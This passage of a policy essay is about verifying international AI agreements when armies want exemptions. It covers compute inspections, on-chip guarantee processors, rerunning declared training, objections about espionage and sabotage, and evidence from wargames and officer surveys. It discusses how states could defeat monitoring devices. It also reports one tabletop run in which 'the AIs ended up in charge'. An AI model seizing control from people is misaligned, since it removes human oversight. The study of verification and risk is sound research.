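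The real figures could be better or worse. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), no published study measures how often power readings lead analysts to mistake other work for AI training. So nobody has a sound basis for the 10 per cent figure, let alone the 60 per cent one.

Honest armies also lose from this, because they can't distinguish themselves from dishonest ones. They could recover some trust by giving monitors a list of exempt sites. A sealed building that wasn't on the list would be as suspicious as before, and monitors would still learn nothing from the listed ones. A state that doesn't want to publish the locations could use what Harack and colleagues call cryptographic escrow. It would hand over an encrypted list and decrypt a single entry when another member asked about a particular building. The state couldn't add the building afterwards, because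 the encrypted list would already be fixed.

### Looking at the racks and not the files

Under managed access, military sites would allow limited visits instead of being completely exempt. Escorted inspectors could count the chips in each rack of a military computer hall while the host kept screens off and unrelated equipment covered. Ansari rates physical inspection as usable today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that inspections of military production sites would take two to four years to set up, and warns that political will and loss of privacy would probably be large barriers.

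Inspectors could learn a lot about how chips are being used from the cables connecting them, because groups of chips have to exchange far more data to train a large model than to run a finished one. In Scher and Thiergart's example, which uses groups of 128 chips and a language model from Meta, ordinary training needs about 131 gigabytes a second in and out of each group, while running the model needs at most 85 kilobytes a second. They suggest allowing fast links inside each group but limiting traffic between groups to about 125 kilobytes a second. A large training run would then take roughly a hundred times as long, even with training methods designed for slow connections.

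Limiting data transfer speeds would suit an army that wants to use large models but doesn't need to train them. Inspectors would check the wiring without seeing any files. But loading the model at the limited speed would take about 75 days, so the equipment would need a switch that allowed fast transfers every couple of days. Someone would have to use cameras or frequent visits to make sure the army switched it back. Scher and Thiergart call their figures illustrative because training methods keep improving.

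Keeping AI computers away from sensitive bases would make such visits easier to accept. Harack and colleagues observe that an inspector learns little from walking past a rack of AI chips but may learn a great deal from walking past an advanced weapon. Scher and Thiergart rate this separation as highly feasible within one to two years. Outsiders wouldn't learn anything about a classified model from separation alone, but an army could reasonably close fewer places to inspectors. Armies would lose some convenience, and a commander who needs a model to work when communications fail will still want some chips on the base.

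### Checks that reveal only compliance

Engineers are also trying to design checks that reveal only one fact, such as whether a training run stayed under the limit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record timestamped hashes of all traffic in and out of a data centre. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal them. If a monitor later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared jobs accounted for the recorded traffic. The design addresses only known clusters, so it wouldn't help find undeclared ones.

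Aarne and Petrie propose placing a small "guarantee processor", still in development, next to the AI chip in a tamper-proof case. It would monitor the chip and certify that it followed an agreed rule. Ansari cites an estimate that metering built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Harack and colleagues think that devices outside the chip might take only several months of concentrated work, though they list many open questions about cost and scale. They judge that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect the prospects of verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited".

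If an army retrained a commercial model on secret intelligence reports, a working device could confirm, without disclosing the reports, that the job was small enough to be permitted. It couldn't confirm that officers weren't using the model to pick targets, because that depends on what people do with the answers. Aarne and Petrie concede that even a chip flying a drone would have difficulty detecting whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. Harack and colleagues say their method doesn't cover models that consult outside tools such as the internet. That would be a serious gap for military systems, which increasingly draw on live databases.

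Inspectors could test whether an operator's records are accurate by rerunning some of the declared work. During training, the operator would save copies of the model at intervals and log the data used between them. Inspectors would pick an interval at random, repeat that stretch of training on computers both sides trust, and check that the result matches the next saved copy. Hardware can cause small differences, so inspectors would have to allow some tolerance. According to Ansari, this method is also at the research stage.

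To have a classified model checked, the army would have to bring its secret training data to the trusted computers. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together and that deletes the data afterwards. An intelligence agency might conceivably send logistics records there, but it is hard to imagine it sending intercepted phone calls. Even a perfect match would show only that the declared job was real, so inspectors would still need to account for the rest of the chips' time.

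| Remedy | Readiness | What it could show about a model on a classified network | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Inspection is possible now, but military sites would need years of preparation | How many chips could be running it and how they are connected | What the model is and what it is for |
| Separate AI buildings | One to two years | Nothing directly | Anything the army keeps on the base |
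| Compliance-only devices | In research | Whether recorded jobs followed the rule | Chips without a device, and how people use the answers |
| Rerunning declared work | In research | Whether the declared training took place | Undeclared training, and data the army won't release |

The two methods still in research can't replace visits altogether. Harack and colleagues warn that a capable state with unrestricted physical access to hardware can defeat any control built into it. An army could take as long as it liked to dismantle a monitoring device in a building that inspectors never enter. Ansari answers that the device need only show signs of tampering, as seals do in nuclear inspections, rather than resist every attack. But someone has to visit to check the seal, or the device has to keep sending a signal that the army can't fake.

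Harack and colleagues propose a way to monitor AI chips for armies that must keep their computers' location secret. Both sides would inspect a shipping container full of chips at an agreed facility and seal it. The army could then move it anywhere, while sensors inside kept reporting that nobody had opened it. If the signal stopped for longer than an agreed time, the army would have to bring the container back. The signal could give away the location, however, because a rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and time the sensors' reaction. The army also couldn't repair broken chips until the next inspection. Harack and colleagues call the proposal speculative, which seems right, but it is designed around what an army would object to.

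### Spies, targets and saboteurs

A defence ministry would object to monitoring of its sites mainly because inspectors might be spies, an enemy could use a list of sites to choose targets, and a foreign monitoring device might contain a hidden way to disable the computers it is attached to.

Nuclear inspectors have faced the first two objections for decades. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, hosts check inspectors' equipment on arrival and escort them throughout the visit, and some video cameras are not allowed to send live pictures abroad. In 1998 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no substantiated case since 1970 of anyone improperly disclosing its safeguards information. The agency was judging its own record, and a government that discovered a leak might have kept quiet, but the record is still reassuring. As for targeting,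 the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

START I also allowed either side to suspend nearly all of the treaty's verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. An AI agreement could offer armies the same right, and they would probably insist on it. Rivals would then be unable to monitor each other's AI when they feared it most.

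The fear of espionage is better founded for AI than it was for missiles, because a spy who copies a model's files has the model, while one who photographs a missile still has to build it. Armies therefore have good reason to keep inspectors and their devices away from the files, but not from the racks of chips. The fear that inspections would help an enemy target a site is weaker for big sites, since a cluster of 100,000 chips is already visible from space, and much stronger for a small cluster at a field headquarters.

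Sabotage is the hardest objection to answer. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and a Chinese general would surely raise it too. They suggest using two guarantee processors in series, one from each bloc, and locking the system if their outputs disagree. They think the idea could survive the sort of increase that took the cost of security from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. But an enemy might trigger the lock deliberately. Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that lets outsiders switch off their chips. Armies might tolerate a device that reports on them, but are far less likely to accept one that can also shut down their systems.

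Companies object to inspection as well. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. It proposes starting with trial inspections of only the largest computing clusters. If the trials took place at commercial sites, armed forces could see how much inspectors learned before deciding whether to admit them.

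### Is a partial agreement better than none?

The case for accepting exemptions starts from how nuclear inspection developed. The first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors. Governments extended them to all declared nuclear facilities during the 1960s, and to undeclared ones only after Iraq's secret programme was exposed in 1991. Short-notice inspections are now routine, but governments would at first have considered them an unacceptable breach of sovereignty, so a negotiator who insisted on the modern rules would probably have got nothing. Baker concludes that AI monitoring should likewise begin with a limited system that is easy to strengthen.

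Nuclear inspections offer a precedent for leaving armed forces out. Countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the states with nuclear weapons volunteered to accept inspectors at their own commercial plants. Their weapons sites stayed closed, but the offer helped win support for the inspection system. The United States and China could open their commercial data centres on the same terms. In the earlier example, inspections would then cover 900,000 of the 1,000,000 chips, and intelligence agencies could concentrate on the rest.

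The argument against exempting military sites is that a weak agreement can be worse than none. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) argues that the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of formal verification undermined later efforts to strengthen the treaty. An exemption for military AI could do similar damage. Governments that kept the rules would fall behind those that used the exemption, while the public believed that a limit was in force. Contractors working under the exemption would also defend it, because they would lose business if it ended. Aarne and Petrie fear that if checks cover only some data centres, governments may continue the race in the others.

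Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under standard safeguards. When governments tightened the system in the 1990s, the improvements that needed ratification took years longer than those the International Atomic Energy Agency could adopt by majority vote. An AI agreement that required every parliament to approve a reduction in the cap on exempt chips would fall behind the technology almost immediately.

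How much a military exemption weakens an agreement depends on what the agreement promises. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed some states to have nuclear weapons, so those states could keep inspectors out of their weapons sites without breaking it. An AI agreement that requires companies to test their models before release could leave armies out and still make those models safer. But a ban on training models above a certain size can't work if it exempts enough chips to train one. If armies insist on an exemption that large, negotiators would do better to call the agreement a rule for civilian AI, so that no government mistakes it for a limit on its rivals' armed forces.

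## What simulations and surveys suggest officials would do

No government has yet had to decide how many military chips to exempt from an AI treaty, or whether to let inspectors see the rest. Researchers have tried to learn how officials might handle such choices by running simulations in which people lead imaginary states, and by surveying officers about military AI. This work provides little evidence so far, because most of the simulations are about crises rather than agreements, and the surveys cover officers' views on using AI but not on letting foreigners inspect it.

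### Agreements in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise, in which players talk through a scenario and make moves. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all. In the standard version, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team picks up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue, without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then works out the results of all the moves at once. Teams also have a budget and points for soft, hard and cyber power.

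International agreements and challenges to them both emerged repeatedly in these games. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports two other patterns the developers found. Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it a lower priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. If players expect that, the leader has a reason to hide how far ahead it is, a motive that the race models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu leave out.

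These patterns are what the three senior facilitators recalled in a structured interview, so they can't support a claim that, say, a third of agreements collapsed. The people drawing the lessons also helped to design the game, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI.

One early online game shows how an agreement could fail. Its five players came from a training camp for AI safety researchers. The American team pushed for a deal. After six years of game time, both governments and both companies, Alphabet and Tencent, agreed to stop most work on more capable AI and concentrate on safety. Each government would police its own company. The deal had no arbiter, and at first it didn't cover companies that nobody was playing, which continued their research.

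China had been secretly building up its cyber power since the first turn. Under an early draft of the deal, China would have promised not to hack and given up a point of cyber power, but China's player left that line out of the revised text, and an American player signed in a hurry without noticing. When China came close to winning, the Americans agreed to ignore Alphabet's research on cyber weapons, in breach of the deal. Alphabet then openly began work on human-level AI as well. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and the United States responded with nuclear weapons, but China still won.

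The deal had no monitoring and broke down, which is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's work, but the game's rules also contributed a lot. A player could win by getting three points ahead of everyone else in one kind of power for a single round, and the players could not all win, so racing was a good strategy. One of the Americans later wished for a version with a cooperative ending.

The players' reasons are also a poor guide to what generals would do. Alphabet's player wanted to do the research in secret but didn't understand how secret moves worked, so what looked like an open breach was a beginner's mistake. China's player asked for the role expecting the others to be kind people they could outmanoeuvre. An American player kept switching between imitating a real administration and playing an altruist in the White House.

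A bigger limitation for studying armed forces is that one team usually plays a whole state. The same people play both the army and the foreign ministry, so the army can't hide a programme from the diplomats and leave them to defend a lie, as happened with Soviet biological weapons. Designers could fix this fairly easily by giving the defence ministry its own player, its own budget and the right to withhold information from the diplomats.

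### Exercises with only one government

RAND runs the largest recent series of simulations, called Infinite Potential. According to Rich Girven, a member of the team behind it, policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders had played 52 sessions across nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player-hours. Each session lasts two hours, so the average group had at least 13 people. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

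*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to a military race. Players advise the US president. They first learn from American intelligence that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has already crossed a performance threshold that it equates with AGI, and asks the government for help.

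Players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first state to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive measures, even though these would mean bypassing normal government procedures. This fits the race models, in which rivals act more recklessly when the winner gains a decisive advantage.

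It also suggests that the same official could support or oppose an agreement depending on the technical briefing they receive. A defence ministry that controls the briefing would have a good deal of influence over the decision without formally objecting to a treaty.

Players in these simulations wanted the government to get better at understanding advanced AI at home and abroad. They were asking for something like verification, but a one-sided kind that intelligence agencies can provide without their own country admitting outside inspectors.

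Two Moonshots can't show whether players would accept inspectors or run hidden projects. All the players are on the American side, so they can recommend an understanding with China but can't find out whether China would agree. They also hear about the Chinese programme at the start, so the scenario assumes that intelligence agencies have already detected it, which is the hard part. A version in which the agencies disagreed about whether the programme existed would be more useful for this question.

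*Infinite Potential*, a companion report by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) on another scenario, Robot Insurgency, has the same limitation. In its four runs, players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that handles national security for the president. They prioritised rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, tougher infrastructure and a response plan written before the crisis, all of which a government can do alone. But the scenario puts players in the middle of an emergency, when few people would start drafting a treaty.

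Two other exercises had players who knew more about defence, though neither was about joining an agreement. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran games simulating crises between nuclear powers for people with at least ten years of national security experience. The organisers varied how much players knew about a rival's use of AI, according to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, describes a Hoover Institution game about Taiwan, run between August 2023 and November 2024, in which players, including military officers and officials, had to decide how to use a new AI tool.

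The CSIS design would be easy to adapt, though. Organisers could give every group the same declaration from a rival, telling some groups that inspectors had checked it and others that no one had. If both sets of players made the same choices, that would be some evidence against the idea that inspection calms rivals.

### How much the role card decides

Two runs of a tabletop exercise called AI Futures show how much starting assumptions can affect the result. In one, the instructions made the American leadership unusually competent and worried about AI. The United States led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans easily kept control. The other run gave those qualities to China instead. China couldn't get a pause, and the AIs ended up in charge.

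The likely reason is that the United States had far more computing power. China readily accepted a deal when the United States offered one, because the alternative was losing the race. When China wanted the deal, it had nothing to offer the United States, which was ahead and not interested, and it couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support the deal. The second run also began only about nine months before AI became far more capable than people. One participant thought China should have pushed for a deal earlier and harder.

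Two runs are very little evidence, and the role in the first more or less called for cooperation. Still, the comparison suggests that the leading state's willingness matters more than that of the state behind it. If so, the American refusal to sign at A Coruña was a bigger obstacle than the Chinese one. The opposing argument is that a leading state gives up little by offering a pause that would freeze its lead, and a Chinese general might well see an American pause that way. China accepted the offer in the game, but no real Chinese general took part.

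Even a well-designed exercise provides weak evidence if it is run only a few times. Suppose organisers ran one six times and no team ever started a hidden project. If the runs were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 39 per cent, because a project with that chance of appearing in each run would be absent from all six about 5 per cent of the time. After 43 runs without one, the upper limit would be about 7 per cent. These limits account only for chance, and repeating a game many times won't correct for rules that make secrecy too easy or too difficult.

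### What officers say about military AI

Surveys at least reach members of the military. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports one with nearly 100 responses from American officers. Each officer read nine scenarios about working alongside AI-enhanced weapons and rated how much they would trust the machine. The researcher built the scenarios by randomly combining features from a list. If officers consistently give higher ratings to scenarios with a particular feature, that feature probably matters to them, even if they would never have mentioned it.

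This method produced more than 800 ratings, which is enough to compare features, but they came from only 100 people and so aren't independent of one another. The officers were a convenience sample and aren't representative of the army or the navy. They also tended to be older, which may have made them more suspicious of AI than younger colleagues.

In an experiment in October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges evaluated the use of AI for high-level decisions in a crisis. Their trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. Research on similar officers also found that some support adopting AI tools they do not trust, and that concern about an AI arms race affects their attitudes.

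The most useful finding here is probably that officers can support AI systems they don't trust. An officer can think a targeting system is unreliable and still want it because the other side will have one. The Dutch defence minister's "prisoner's dilemma" describes the same reasoning. Campaigners sometimes hope that soldiers' doubts about unreliable AI will make armed forces natural allies of a treaty, but these doubts could lead to better testing at home without increasing support for limits.

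Evidence from outside the United States is sparse. In 2019, Galliott and Wyatt surveyed officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy about the risks and benefits they saw in autonomous weapons, and how these affected their willingness to deploy alongside the weapons. The survey is weaker evidence about treaties, since trainee officers don't negotiate them and Australia is a close American ally. A US Army weapons centre has also asked more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, what limits they would want on the autonomy of such weapons.

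There seems to be no comparable published survey of Chinese or Russian officers, who matter at least as much. Polls of the public are a weak substitute. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises an experiment that Rosendorf, Smetana and two colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks affected people similarly in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese respondents were the most supportive of autonomous weapons. In a separate survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, those with hawkish views on foreign policy were more favourable to military AI, as were those who saw AI in general as beneficial. If hawkish officers are also more favourable to military AI, and a military career attracts hawks,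 public polls will overstate how much restraint armed forces want.

### Liking a rule and letting inspectors in

Even a perfect survey about human control would leave out the hardest part to accept, which is letting a foreign inspector read the logs that show who approved each strike, how long they took and what the software had recommended. A better questionnaire would start with the principle and then add verification requirements one at a time: an annual declaration, a visit to a commercial data centre, a visit to a military one, access to the logs. Researchers would learn more from seeing where support collapsed than from the level of support for the principle.

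Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear tests in the early 1960s, when Washington and Moscow both said they wanted to ban all of them. A ban on underground tests would have required on-site inspections, and the two sides couldn't agree on how many to allow. The treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts. A 1962 survey could have found that large majorities of officials on both sides supported a full ban, and wrongly predicted that they would agree to one.

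Officials sometimes reject even the principle of putting human control first. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that a Russian diplomat told a UN debate in May 2023 that many delegations held this view, but that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different". A government may not value oversight even if some of its officers do.

### Where players and governments part ways

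Players in the games reach agreements before they have any way to check compliance, as governments did with biological weapons and have done with most statements on military AI. The missing no-hacking clause is also quite realistic, since negotiators of the UN's AI texts have spent months on single phrases about the military.

Players in simulations are generally much bolder than governments. They sign sweeping limits on research within a few turns and go to war over breaches, whereas states have mostly abstained, delayed or excluded their armed forces from the text. A player with two actions a turn is unlikely to use one to negotiate a military exemption, so games probably underestimate how often armies would avoid an agreement without breaking it. Organisers could correct this by having players bargain over the wording, though that would make the games duller.

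Games also tend to end too early to show how an attack on a rival's AI programme would affect secrecy. In the online game, China's strike on Alphabet came near the end, and the attempt to build human-level AI then failed. Iraq began a secret enrichment project after Israel bombed its reactor, which suggests that such attacks can lead countries to continue the work in secret.
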